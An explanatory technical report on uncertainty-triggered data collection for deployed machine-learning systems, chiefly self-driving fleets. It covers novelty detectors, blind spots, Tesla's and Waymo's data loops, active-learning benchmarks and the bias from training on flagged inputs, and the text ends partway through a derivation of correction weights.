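# How uncertainty-triggered data collection changes a model and its novelty detector

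## What is uncertainty-triggered data collection, and what counts as a blind spot?

Uncertainty-triggered data collection is a way of choosing training data for a machine-learning system that is already in use. The system scores each input for how unfamiliar or uncertain it is, saves those with high scores, and sends them to people to label. Engineers then train the model on the new labels and put the updated model back into service. The method appeals to people who run self-driving cars, robots or image classifiers at scale, because these systems receive far more data than people can label, and the model already handles most of it well. The collection loop is the repeated cycle of these steps.

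The flagging is often done by a novelty detector, also called an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how unfamiliar an input is and flags it if the score is above a threshold. The detector judges familiarity against a reference distribution, which is the data, or a summary of the data, that counts as familiar. This is usually the model's own training data, so training on the flagged inputs changes both the model and what the detector treats as familiar. That makes the loop hard to evaluate. If the flags stop, the model may have learned to handle those inputs, or the detector may now treat them as familiar even though the model still handles them badly.

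### Where the idea comes from

In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) wanted to sort news stories into categories without paying for thousands of labels. Random sampling works badly when a category is rare. If one text in a thousand belongs to the category and the budget covers 500 labels, the sample will usually contain no members of it. Their alternative, uncertainty sampling, starts with a rough classifier and applies it to every unlabelled text. A person labels the few texts whose estimated probability of membership is closest to 0.5, the classifier retrains on everything labelled so far, and the cycle repeats. Lewis and Gale tested this on a pool of 319,463 news titles, starting with three examples of each category and adding four labels a round for 249 rounds. At best, it cut the number of labels needed for a given quality 500-fold.

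Uncertainty-triggered data collection has to use the classifier's own output to guess where the classifier is wrong, because nobody has labelled the data yet. This is a weakness because a single classifier tends to underestimate its true uncertainty. Most problems with blind spots come from relying on that guess.

Lewis and Gale fixed their categories in advance. Bendale and Boult (2014) dropped that assumption in *Towards Open World Recognition*. Their system has a recogniser with a novelty detector that can mark inputs as unknown, a labelling process (done by people in their work), and a learning step that adds the newly labelled classes to the known ones. A later survey, *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), lists choosing which unknowns to label as a separate task, between detecting and labelling them.

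Bendale and Boult also define "open space", the region farther than some radius from every known training example, where a recogniser should not assign a known class with any confidence. Each training example that the collection loop adds therefore removes a ball of that radius around it from open space, whether or not the updated classifier classifies the inputs inside that ball correctly.

### One round of the loop

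On 11 December 2023, in Phoenix, Arizona, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car came up from behind and hit it. Several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes the defect as software that may have wrongly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. Nobody was hurt. The collisions themselves brought the problem to light, and the report mentions no novelty detector. Still, the pickup is a good specimen of an unfamiliar vehicle, and an ideal collection loop would have dealt with it like this:

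1. **Score.** A car meets the pickup, and the novelty detector compares the model's internal features for it with the reference distribution. Few vehicles there face backwards and travel at a slant, so the score is high.
2. **Flag.** The score passes the threshold.
3. **Upload.** The car saves a stretch of sensor data and sends it to the company.
4. **Label.** A person marks what the object is. For a motion forecast the recording supplies much of the answer, since it shows where the pickup went.
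5. **Retrain.** Engineers add the example, ideally with others like it, to the training set and train a new model.
6. **Refit the detector.** Engineers recompute the reference distribution from the enlarged training set. Backwards pickups now count as more familiar.
7. **Redeploy.** The cars receive the new model and the new detector, and the next round begins.

Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, carried out much of such a round at Waymo on recorded driving data. They scored each object by how sparsely populated its region of feature space was, sent the rarest objects to human labellers, labelled the rest automatically, and retrained the model. Other loops use other triggers. A trigger is any rule for choosing which inputs to save for labelling, whether or not it uses uncertainty.

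Retraining and refitting are separate operations, although engineers may run them together. Nothing in the refitting checks that the retraining worked.

### Which uncertainty can a label remove?

A new label is useful only if it can reduce uncertainty. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may give both meanings even odds, as with the coin, but a dictionary would settle the question, while nothing can settle the toss before the coin lands. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means that more data could remove it. The coin toss involves aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the input itself and would remain even with more data.

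The usual way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to compare predictions from several models, or from several plausible settings of one model's parameters. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, and an even split between two answers has an entropy of one bit. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, the average of the separate entropies is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. Suppose two models forecast whether the pickup will follow the tow truck or drive off the way it faces. If each gives even odds, the total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model is certain of the first answer and the other is certain of the second, the averaged prediction is still even odds and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

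Jiang and colleagues apply this distinction to driving, calling objects "rare" or "hard". A vehicle with an odd shape is rare, and more examples should help. A vehicle almost wholly hidden behind a lorry is hard, and more examples wouldn't help because the next one would be just as hidden. They measured how much the scores of five separately trained detectors differed, but this picked out both rare and hard objects. They therefore added a crude filter that kept only objects within 50 metres and with more than 200 laser returns. The filter presumably also discards some rare objects that are far away.

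The textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data could remove, also doesn't specify which data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a counterexample. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In a second region, the label equals a hidden bit that is unrelated to the data from the first. More data from the first region never reduces the one bit of uncertainty in the second, but a single example from the second removes it. In a noisy version, where a small share of the data does come from the second region, n examples remove almost none of the uncertainty until that share reaches roughly one in n. This is a decent argument for triggers. A random sample will hardly ever contain a pickup towed backwards, but a trigger can pick one out of millions of ordinary vehicles, provided that the fleet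 encounters one and the score is high when it does.

The uncertainty score can fall nearly to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same. Young also trained groups of eight small networks on a version of the problem in which the true epistemic uncertainty was always 0.368 nats (a unit of entropy). The networks' disagreement, which is the standard estimate of epistemic uncertainty, fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end because all eight settled on the same hedged answer. This was a toy problem built to demonstrate the effect, and deployed detectors may not behave as badly.

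### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Engineers want to find a model's errors, and they use unfamiliarity and uncertainty as stand-ins. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) object to the habit of linking a model's uncertainty with its accuracy. Uncertainty describes the model's predictions, but establishing their accuracy requires comparing them with outside evidence.

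In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) likewise separate novelty from error. They call the set of inputs on which a model is right its scope, and they show that a model can be right on inputs outside its training distribution and wrong on inputs inside it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their classifier was right on 93.7% of test images. It was still right on 80.4% after they brightened the images by a factor of two, so a detector that flagged every brightened image would mostly flag images the classifier got right. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call this kind of change covariate shift: a dog in a raincoat looks unusual but is still a dog. Showing a fox to a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" is a semantic shift, and no answer it can give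 is right. Guérin and colleagues' classifier also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on, though none of those images were novel to it.

They then simulated a perfect novelty detector, one that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. Even when the novel images all came from new classes, it typically missed more than 7% of the model's errors, because the model also errs on familiar images. That figure depends on the mix of familiar and novel images, and the mix in a benchmark favors the detector. Suppose a model is wrong on 6% of familiar images and on every novel one. With 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,600 errors, or 94%. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 novel ones, which is closer to real driving, it catches 100 of 700, or 14%. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) still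 describes novelty detection as at best a rough proxy for model errors.

Real detectors are far from perfect. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A common detector built on the network's features reached an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one. The network hadn't learned the features that separate dogs from cats because it never needed them in training, so the detector couldn't use them.

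### Four cells and one question

Each kind of input falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model usually gets it right and whether the detector flags it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Model usually right** | False alarm | Handled |
| **Model often wrong** | Flagged weakness | Blind spot |

When a model often errs on a kind of input, that kind is a flagged weakness if the detector flags it and a blind spot if it does not. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, use "blind spots" in nearly this sense, for errors that a model makes with high confidence. In their example, a model trained on images of black dogs and of white and brown cats confidently labels a white dog a cat. They define blind spots by the model's confidence, whereas this report defines them by the detector's flag, so a blind spot here depends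 on both the model and the detector. Lowering the detector's threshold turns some blind spots into flagged weaknesses without changing the model.

The same division applies to the error rate. Over the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs that the system meets in use,

total error = flagged error + unflagged error,

where flagged error is the share of all inputs that are both wrong and flagged, and unflagged error is the share that are wrong and not flagged. The loop measures the first term as a by-product, since labellers see the flagged inputs anyway. The second term needs labels for inputs that the detector passed over.

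Suppose the loop has just processed the towed pickup, a flagged weakness. In the good case, the new model predicts the pickup's motion correctly and the new detector no longer flags it, so the pickup has moved from "wrong and flagged" to "right and not flagged". In the bad case, the loop collected enough examples to change the reference distribution but too few to change the model's predictions. The pickup has then moved to "wrong and not flagged", and the loop has created a blind spot. The flags stop in both cases, and the rest of the evidence has to show which one is more common.

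A fall in the flag rate, the share of inputs that the detector flags, does not show whether the model has learned or the detector has merely stopped flagging many of the model's errors. In an invented example, a fleet meets a million objects a day and its detector flags 2,000 of them. The model gets 600 of the flagged objects and 400 of the unflagged ones wrong, for 1,000 errors in all. After a round of the loop, the detector flags 500 objects, and the model gets 100 of those wrong. If the model has learned, unflagged errors are still 400 and the total has halved to 500. If the detector has stopped flagging errors, unflagged errors have risen to 900 and the total is still 1,000.

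Retraining can also make a model worse on inputs that nobody flagged. *Continual Novelty Detection* (Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driving model that first learns cars and pedestrians and later adds bicycles and motorcycles. It calls inputs "forgotten" if such a model once got them right but gets them wrong after a later stage of learning. A forgotten kind of input that the detector still treats as familiar is also a new blind spot.

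There is some direct evidence that a detector performs worse when it counts the model's mistakes as familiar. Guérin and colleagues tested a detector that draws boxes in feature space around the training examples of each class and flags whatever falls outside. Fitted on all the training data, it caught 75% of the model's errors on average. When they left out the training examples that the model misclassified, it caught 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The gain is small, but the CIFAR-10 classifier had misclassified only about one training image in 400. A collection loop adds inputs that the model had trouble with, so the model could still misclassify a much larger share of them after retraining.

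## How do self-driving fleets choose what to learn from, and how much does it help?

A self-driving car can record, send and process only a limited fraction of its data stream, which is mostly ordinary traffic and contains few rare scenes (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026, *From Big Data to Fast Data*). Triggers determine which small part of the data the fleet keeps. If no trigger fires, the fleet keeps no recording, so nobody can label the input later.

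Reis and colleagues divide triggers into two kinds. Some use only the input itself, for example a threshold on a raw signal or the presence of a certain object. Others compare the input with data the fleet has already collected. For finding blind spots, the source of the signal matters more than this distinction. A signal from the model is likely to be missing where the model is confidently wrong, while a signal from elsewhere can still appear there.

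### Where the signal comes from

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own uncertainty. A car that sees the pickup being towed backwards through Phoenix saves the recording if the model's forecast is split between the pickup following the tow truck and driving off the way it faces. If the model confidently predicts that the pickup will drive off, the car saves nothing. This trigger therefore misses confident errors, and it also fires on objects that are hard to make out. A novelty detector that uses the model's internal features can flag the pickup even when the forecast is confident, but only if those features distinguish it from ordinary vehicles.

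Disagreement between separately trained models also reveals some confident errors. Where the training data doesn't determine the answer, the models may give different answers, each with high confidence. In the version that Jiang and colleagues built at Waymo, a model that fails to detect an object gives it a score of zero, so the trigger can flag a vehicle that some of the five models miss, but not one that all five miss. Models trained on the same labels probably share a fair number of mistakes.

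Sensors can also contradict each other. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how lidar measures shape, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed through rain, fog or dust. If radar detects a solid object where the camera model detects an empty road, one of them is wrong, and the car's software can flag the conflict without a label. Comparing sensors this way can catch errors about what is there and where it is. It probably wouldn't have caught the error with the pickup, because the suspected fault was in the forecast of its motion.

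Comparing the model's outputs over time would have had a better chance of catching the error. The car forecasts where the pickup will be in three seconds, then checks whether it was right. Detections that flicker, such as a cyclist who is present in one frame and gone in the next, can also reveal errors. These comparisons miss consistent errors, such as a sign that the model misreads the same way in every frame.

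A human driver's actions can also signal which data to collect. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists emergency braking, sharp turns and close encounters among the events that a car should save. In shadow mode, the software makes predictions without controlling the car, and engineers compare those predictions with what the driver did or what happened next. Human intervention can expose errors that the model is confident about, but only if those errors would have changed the driving. It can't expose errors that human drivers also make, and a driverless taxi has no driver to compare with.

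An engineer can also search for a kind of scene by giving a phrase such as "vehicle towed backwards" to a model that matches text with images. This can find scenes whether or not the driving model was uncertain about them, but someone has to think of the category first, and the search model has to recognise it.

A separate critic reviews the driving and flags behaviour that looks unsafe, illegal or clumsy. It can catch a confident perception error through its consequences, such as the car braking late or passing too close. It misses errors that did not lead to bad driving, and any kind of bad driving it has not learned to recognise.

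Reports from police, riders and other road users don't depend on the company's models, so they can reveal errors that every other trigger missed. Waymo discovered the problem with the pickup only through two collisions, and outside reports also helped reveal its later problems with school buses and construction zones. But such reports are rare, arrive late, and cover only what somebody noticed.

Engineers usually mix these signals. Xu and colleagues condense common practice into a score for the value of a scene s:

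V(s) = w₁ · R(s) + w₂ · U(s | θ) + w₃ · D(s | training data)

Here R is physical risk, U is the epistemic uncertainty of a model with parameters θ, D is the scene's distance from the training data, and the three w's are weights. They add that a scene loses its training value as U falls. This is true if U fell because the model learned the scene. But U also falls if the model becomes confidently wrong, and D falls as soon as the scene joins the training set. Only the risk term, which is based on physical measurements, would still mark the scene as worth revisiting.

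### Tesla's data engine and Waymo's Critic

The best-known fleet loop is the one Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, presented in 2021. *Andrej Karpathy Talks Tesla Autopilot & Multi-Task Learning* (Morris, 2019) had already quoted him as saying that "you spin this data engine loop over and over", with the network's errors added to its training set each time. According to *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21*, the newsletter Dynamically Typed's summary of the later talk, Tesla's cars were running 221 hand-written triggers. Engineers deployed a model in shadow mode, watched its predictions, adjusted the triggers, turned wrong predictions into tests, added similar examples to the training set and retrained. They went through this loop seven times.

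The resulting dataset contained one million ten-second clips, or about 2,800 hours of video, with six billion labelled objects, and took up 1.5 petabytes. The labels came from people, from the radar that Tesla was about to abandon, and from neural networks too large to run in a car. Tesla had roughly a million cars on the road, so the triggers and engineers had selected an average of about ten seconds of video per car.

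Hand-written triggers that compare the camera with the radar, or the prediction with the driver's actions, can catch errors the model was confident about. But someone has to write each trigger, and so needs some idea of what might go wrong. Dynamically Typed suggests a truck carrying unlit traffic lights as a possible 222nd trigger. The tests made from wrong predictions are a sound idea because they stay in place after the flags have stopped, but they cover only errors that somebody has already found.

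In Waymo's August 2026 account, the signal comes instead from a separate AI system, the Critic, which looks for undesirable driving by the company's driving system, the Driver. The Critic searches the millions of miles that the cars cover each week and tens of billions of simulated miles. It checks safety, compliance with traffic law, how smoothly the car turns and how comfortable the braking feels. Engineers can then spend their time on the most complex cases. Waymo writes that without a good Critic, the Driver risks evaluating its own performance.

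That is a fair description of the problem with uncertainty triggers. How well a critic avoids it depends on how the critic was trained. A critic trained on the same recordings and labels as the Driver could make the same mistakes, and would then fail to flag them. A critic that checks a drive against physical measurements, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, is less likely to do this, as long as the sensors and software detected that vehicle.

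*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) is a review from the chip company Qualcomm. Its updated version puts Tesla's supervised driving data at over 9 billion miles by early 2026. It also describes how Waymo feeds driving flagged by its Critic into a simulator for further training. According to Xu and colleagues, Waymo tends to try to demonstrate safety in simulation before release, while Tesla tends to rely on exposure to real roads and quick updates. They caution that outsiders can't fully observe either system.

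Neither company's account includes a controlled comparison between its loop and a simple alternative, such as labelling the same number of randomly chosen clips. Karpathy reported that the new camera-only system had higher precision and recall than its predecessor, which also used radar, but because the sensors differed, that result is little evidence about how Tesla chose its clips. Experiments are needed to isolate the effect of that choice.

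### Uncertainty against random choice

In *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2020), Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues describe a system they built at NVIDIA to choose training images for driving. In active learning, a model helps choose its own training examples. They had 847,000 labelled training images and 33,000 test images, with boxes around cars, pedestrians, bicycles, traffic signs and traffic lights. They trained six models on 100,000 randomly chosen images, hid the labels of the rest, and let the models choose 200,000 more. Then they trained a new model from scratch on everything chosen so far.

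Their main score measures disagreement among the six models. Each model gives a probability, at each position in the image, that an object of a certain class is centred there. The score at that position is

MI = H(average of the six probabilities) − average of the six values of H,

where H is entropy. This is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The highest value anywhere in the image becomes the score of the whole image, so one puzzling bicycle is enough. Averaging over the image would bury that bicycle under a street full of ordinary cars.

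The table gives the retrained model's accuracy, measured as mean average precision on a scale of 0 to 100, for several ways of choosing the images. It also gives the number of boxes in the labels.

| How the images were chosen | Accuracy | Boxes (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 73.36 | 3.70 |
| Disagreement of six models, highest value | 75.30 | 4.77 |
| Entropy of one model's predictions, averaged over the image | 73.53 | 6.82 |
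| Entropy summed over predicted boxes | 75.71 | 7.11 |
| Disagreement within one model, parts of it switched off at random | 71.98 | 3.10 |

In Haussmann and colleagues' comparison, choosing images by ensemble disagreement beat random choice by about two points, a real gain on a dataset of this size. Each method selected the same number of images, but those chosen by disagreement held 29% more boxes than the random ones. Summed entropy did slightly better than disagreement, but its images held 92% more boxes than the random ones. Labellers draw each box separately, so both methods required more labelling work, and part of their advantage over random choice may come from the extra labels. Haussmann and colleagues recognise this problem and prefer the disagreement score because of it. A random sample with the same number of boxes would have been a stricter baseline.

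Training six models takes a lot of compute, so a popular shortcut is to run a single model several times with random parts of it switched off. The last row shows that this shortcut did worse here than choosing at random.

When Haussmann and colleagues picked the 200,000 images with the lowest disagreement, accuracy was 68.01, more than five points lower than with randomly chosen images. On average, the models learn little from images they agree on. A team that tracks average accuracy would therefore have good reason to leave those images unlabelled, including any on which all six models make the same error.

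Neighbouring video frames look alike and get similar scores, so a batch of the most uncertain images can contain the same crossing many times. Selecting for both uncertainty and variety addresses this. In one method, the chance of picking an image is proportional to its uncertainty multiplied by its distance, in feature space, from the nearest image already picked. In a test with batches of 10,000 images, the best method of this kind outperformed uncertainty alone by up to 0.95% and random selection by up to 1.5%.

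They also ran an A/B test against manual selection in a production-like setting. The system chose from more than 2 million images recorded by cars on the road, including noisy and irrelevant ones, and they report an improvement there too. This experiment is the closest of these to a working fleet. But the measure in all of these experiments is average accuracy, which can rise even if performance on some rare kind of vehicle does not improve.

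### Rare is not the same as hard

Jiang and colleagues looked at rare vehicles directly. Their estimate of density in feature space starts with a detector, which draws a box around each vehicle it finds in the laser scan. The system then takes the detector's internal features inside that box, compresses them into a shorter list of numbers x, and passes x to a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns a reversible function f, which maps a complicated cloud of points onto a simple bell-shaped one whose density is known exactly. The density at x follows from

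log p(x) = log p(f(x)) + log |det(df/dx)|,

where the second term corrects for the way f stretches or squeezes the space around x. The rareness of the object is −log p(x). Earlier attempts to run such flows on raw pixels had often given *higher* densities to unfamiliar images, because the flows picked up local texture. Working on the detector's features avoids much of that.

The rareness score uses features from the boxes that the detector draws, so a vehicle that the detector misses altogether gets no score. This trigger can find unusual vehicles that the model detected but perhaps mishandled, and some other signal is needed to find those it missed.

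Jiang and colleagues used the Waymo Open Dataset, which has 1,150 scenes of 20 seconds each. They kept the labels for a tenth of the training scenes and hid the rest. A track follows one object through a recording, and each method could request labels for 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those hidden. The system assigned its own labels, called pseudo-labels, to the remaining tracks. The researchers used vehicles longer than seven metres, roughly 4% of the total, as a stand-in for rare vehicles.

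Large vehicles made up 2.6% of the tracks selected at random. Selecting by disagreement among five models raised their share to 13.7%, and adding the crude filter against distant and sparsely scanned objects raised it to 24.6%. The density method reached 30.6% without the filter and 31.9% with it. Disagreement alone therefore reached just over half the share it reached with the filter, but it also selected objects that were merely hard to see.

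Jiang and colleagues also tested an "oracle" that used the hidden labels to select tracks on which the model had erred or been unsure. After retraining on these tracks, the model's average precision on large vehicles was 0.341, compared with 0.355 for random selection and 0.483 for selection by density. The model's worst errors were mostly on objects that nobody could make out, and training on more of them did not help. It therefore matters to separate rare objects from hard ones, because even a trigger that identifies errors perfectly can be a poor guide to what the model can learn.

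A simple rule, selecting the tracks with the largest predicted boxes, reached 0.498 on large vehicles, slightly better than density, but did worse on vehicles overall, at 0.865 compared with 0.882 for density. Density is useful for finding rare things that engineers haven't identified in advance, since a hand-made rule will find the ones they already know they want.

With a stronger automatic labeller for the remaining tracks, the full method improved precision on large vehicles by 31% over the same kind of training without chosen tracks. Doubling the budget to 6% of the hidden tracks produced a model that, with 16% of the labelling, matched one trained on all the human labels for both regular and large vehicles. This is good evidence that the loop can repair a flagged weakness, but weaker evidence about rare vehicles of normal size, which the length rule counts as regular. The rarest objects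 in the dataset also included a motorcycle under a trailer, boxes around vehicle parts such as a truck's loading ramp, and a few labelling mistakes.

### Choosing by what the car would do

A rare vehicle may not affect how the car should drive, so Lu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *ActiveAD*, chose training scenes by their effect on the planned route. They used nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 twenty-second scenes, and a network that plans a route from camera images. The first tenth of the training scenes covered a range of weather, light, speed and manoeuvres. The partly trained network then scored every unlabelled scene on three criteria to select the next two tenths.

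The first, displacement error, is the average distance between the network's planned route and the route the human driver took. It needs no labelling because the car records its own path. The second rises as the planned route comes closer to another road user's predicted path. The third, the only pure uncertainty signal, is the entropy of the forecasts for nearby vehicles, with closer vehicles weighted more heavily.

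Lu and colleagues compared this with random selection and three standard methods. Coreset picks scenes that are spread out in feature space. VAAL trains a second network to distinguish unlabelled scenes from labelled ones, so it is the closest of the three to a novelty detector. ActiveFT uses features from a network trained on other images.

| Share of training scenes | Method | Distance from human route | Collision rate |
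|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | All scenes | 0.70 m | 0.25% |
| 30% | Random | 0.78 m | 0.37% |
| 30% | Coreset | 0.73 m | 0.54% |
| 30% | VAAL | 0.81 m | 0.35% |
| 30% | ActiveFT | 0.78 m | 0.39% |
| 30% | ActiveAD | 0.68 m | 0.21% |

None of the standard methods clearly beats random choice on both measures. With Coreset, the model plans closer to the human route than with random choice but collides more often than with any other method. With VAAL, it plans slightly farther from the human route and collides slightly less often. ActiveAD matches training on all the scenes, but its slight lead over the full dataset is weak evidence that it does better. There are at most 300 scenes outside the training set, with two labelled frames a second, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points in collisions is a handful of frames.

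Measured error is one of the criteria that work here, whereas choosing by true error was useless in Waymo's oracle experiment. Planning errors are probably easier to learn from than detection errors. A detector often misses a vehicle because something hides it, and no label will change that. When a planned route departs from the one a human drove through the same scene, the human's route gives the network an answer it can often learn. Choosing by displacement error alone brought the planned route to 0.70 metres from the human one but left collisions at 0.35%, close to the figure for random selection. Adding the distance to other road users lowered collisions to 0.26%, and adding the uncertainty of the forecasts for those road users lowered them to 0.21%.

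So each score mostly improved the abilities it measured, while unmeasured abilities suffered. Lu and colleagues say that training on the chosen 30% still leaves the network much worse at perceiving objects and predicting their motion than training on the full dataset. A fleet that relied on this trigger could plan well on its test scenes while its perception lagged, leaving it poorly prepared for new situations.

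### The data engines of 2025 and 2026

More recent systems rely less on a single uncertainty score. The Mcity Data Engine from the University of Michigan searches for objects by name. In *Mcity Data Engine*, Bogdoll, Ananta and colleagues (2025) tried it on fisheye cameras above road junctions in Ann Arbor to improve detection of pedestrians and cyclists. These cameras form a roadside network rather than a fleet of cars, but they also produce too much video. Five vision models look for the named objects, and the system accepts an object only if at least three of them find it. Keeping only frames with several pedestrians or cyclists discarded 99.34% of the video.

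The team labelled 100 of the remaining frames, which more than doubled the number of labelled people in their dataset, and retrained a small detector. Its mean average precision rose by 17.45%, but its recall, the share of people it finds, fell by 2.45%. Saving the model at a different point in training instead raised recall by 26.05% but lowered precision by 39.16%. The team ran only one round and did not label 100 random frames for comparison.

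A named search does not depend on the model being trained, but it does depend on the search models, which also miss some objects. On the team's labelled images, the best of the five found 44% of the pedestrians and cyclists and the worst found 25%, before applying the rule that three must agree. People whom these models tend to miss, perhaps because of the fisheye distortion, will seldom be shown to a labeller.

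Xiaomi's car division starts from failures that people have checked. In *DriveFoundry* (2026), published in November, the driving model proposes several manoeuvres and then ranks them. The authors split the loss from a bad decision into two parts:

total gap = (best possible − best proposed) + (best proposed − chosen)

The first part is large when the model never proposed the right manoeuvre, and the model then needs new examples of that manoeuvre. The second part is large when the model proposed the right manoeuvre but ranked it too low, and it then needs better judgements of outcomes. Human reviewers add missing labels and correct wrong ones. Engineers then retrain the model on these corrections and a sample of the old data, which helps preserve existing abilities, and test the new model on related cases.

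This loop is more careful than "flag, label, retrain" because it diagnoses the cause of an error before collecting data. In 1,607 simulated scenarios, the larger Xiaomi model came too close to another road user in 19.1% of cases, against 21.9% for a much larger NVIDIA model, although the Xiaomi model made slightly less progress along its route. But the experiments add and remove parts of the model, and none compares the loop with another way of choosing data. The paper leaves the effects of repeated training cycles to later work.

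In one of those experiments, the authors trained two variants of the model, each with 20,000 new examples aimed at two known weaknesses: roadworks that block the lane, and stationary vehicles that the car must go round. Half the examples looked similar but required no such manoeuvre. The variant with a causal reasoning step handled 84.5% of the roadworks clips and 73.5% of the stationary-vehicle clips correctly. The variant without that step handled 60.5% and 45.5%. A fleet can therefore find a weakness, collect thousands of examples of it and still often fail on it if the model isn't built to learn which situations require the manoeuvre.

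Reis and colleagues want to move more of the data-collection loop into the car. They object that most novelty detectors in use compare new inputs with a picture of what is normal that changes only when engineers retrain and redeploy. They propose that the car keep a running summary of the data collected so far and a target for what the dataset should look like. The car would save an input only if it brings the summary closer to the target, and would then update the summary at once. They present a formal model but no driving experiment.

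Updating the car's summary of familiar data within moments of each recording would certainly save storage, because the car would stop collecting towed pickups after the first few. But the car would then treat towed pickups as familiar before anyone had labelled the recordings, and long before a new model had learned from them. Robot fleets with adaptive thresholds already use a version of this approach.

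### What a replayed dataset leaves out

Most of these experiments are replays. The researchers take an already recorded and labelled dataset, hide most of the labels, use a trigger to select examples, and reveal the labels for those examples. Every method faces the same scenes, so the comparison is fair and anyone can repeat it. Replays are also attractive because they save resources. Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025) report in *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection* that training a single detector on driving data can take up to 282 GPU hours, and a test over several rounds needs many such runs. They propose skipping the training and judging a selection by how closely its objects resemble those of the target setting. That may be a sensible way to compare selection methods with less computing, but it can't show whether a model has learned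 anything from the objects, which is what is in doubt when a detector stops flagging them.

A replay on a research dataset may understate how much a good trigger helps, because the scenes have already been selected. Haussmann and colleagues remark that most images in such a dataset are therefore informative, so even random selection does fairly well. *ALBench* (2022), a framework for comparing active learning methods, makes the same point and predicts larger gains on raw data, which is noisy and repetitive.

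For blind spots, the bias is in the opposite direction. A scene that no car recorded is missing from the pool the triggers choose from, and usually from the test set as well. If nuScenes contains no pickup towed backwards, Coreset, VAAL, ActiveAD and random choice all score the same on towed pickups, and even a perfect result would not reveal the gap. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues name the size of existing datasets as a limit of their study, because mining cannot find rare objects beyond those in the dataset.

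In a replay, the other cars also don't react to what the test car does. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video. A retrained model brakes and turns at different moments from the old one, so it gets into situations that the old recordings don't contain. NVIDIA's pool of 2 million road images is less tidy than research datasets, but it also contains only images saved from earlier drives, and the test could count errors only on labelled images.

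## How does training on flagged inputs change the model?

A trigger picks inputs because they are unusual, so unusual inputs are over-represented in the training set it builds. Large vehicles would appear about twelve times as often in a training set made only of the tracks that Jiang and colleagues chose by density as in one made of random tracks. Engineers want this shift, but it also changes what training optimises, which can make the model better or worse.

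### The training loss no longer measures the road

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are. If labelled examples are a random sample of the deployment distribution, the average loss on fresh examples estimates the loss in use. It no longer does when a trigger selects which inputs are labelled.

Suppose 99% of the objects a fleet meets are ordinary and 1% are unusual, and the model gets 2% of the ordinary ones and 30% of the unusual ones wrong. Its error on the road is

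0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30% = 2.28%.

A trigger now fills the training set with equal numbers of each kind of input. The average error on that set is 16%, about seven times the true average.

An overestimate can rank models in the wrong order, which does more harm than the overestimate itself. Suppose a second model gets 3% of the ordinary objects and 20% of the unusual ones wrong. Its error on the collected set averages 11.5%, so training that minimises this average selects it over the first model. On the road, its error is 3.17%, and it makes 39% more mistakes than the first model.

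The standard correction is to weight each example by how much the trigger over- or under-represents its kind. If p(x) is the share of input x in deployment, q(x) its share in the collected data and L(x) the model's loss on it, then

Σ p(x) · L(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) / q(x)] · L(x).

The left side is the deployment loss. The right side is an average over the collected data, with each loss multiplied by the importance weight p(x)/q(x). In the example, ordinary objects get a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and unusual ones 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The weighted averages are 2.28% for the first model and 3.17% for the second, which match their deployment losses.

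A team might still prefer the second model, because misjudging a pickup that sticks out into the lane can cause a collision, while misjudging a parked car may only cause needless braking. Giving unusual objects extra weight is a reasonable way to account for that difference in harm, but somebody should choose the weighting deliberately. Otherwise it depends on where an engineer happened to set the trigger's threshold.

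### Correcting the bias, and why it can backfire

The formula assumes that the chance of collecting each input is known and stays the same. In a collection loop it changes, because the model retrains between rounds and labelled inputs leave the pool. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for this case. Suppose the system labels M inputs, one at a time, from a pool of N. The m-th input chosen gets the weight

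v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) · q) − 1],

where q is the probability with which the system picked that input at that step.

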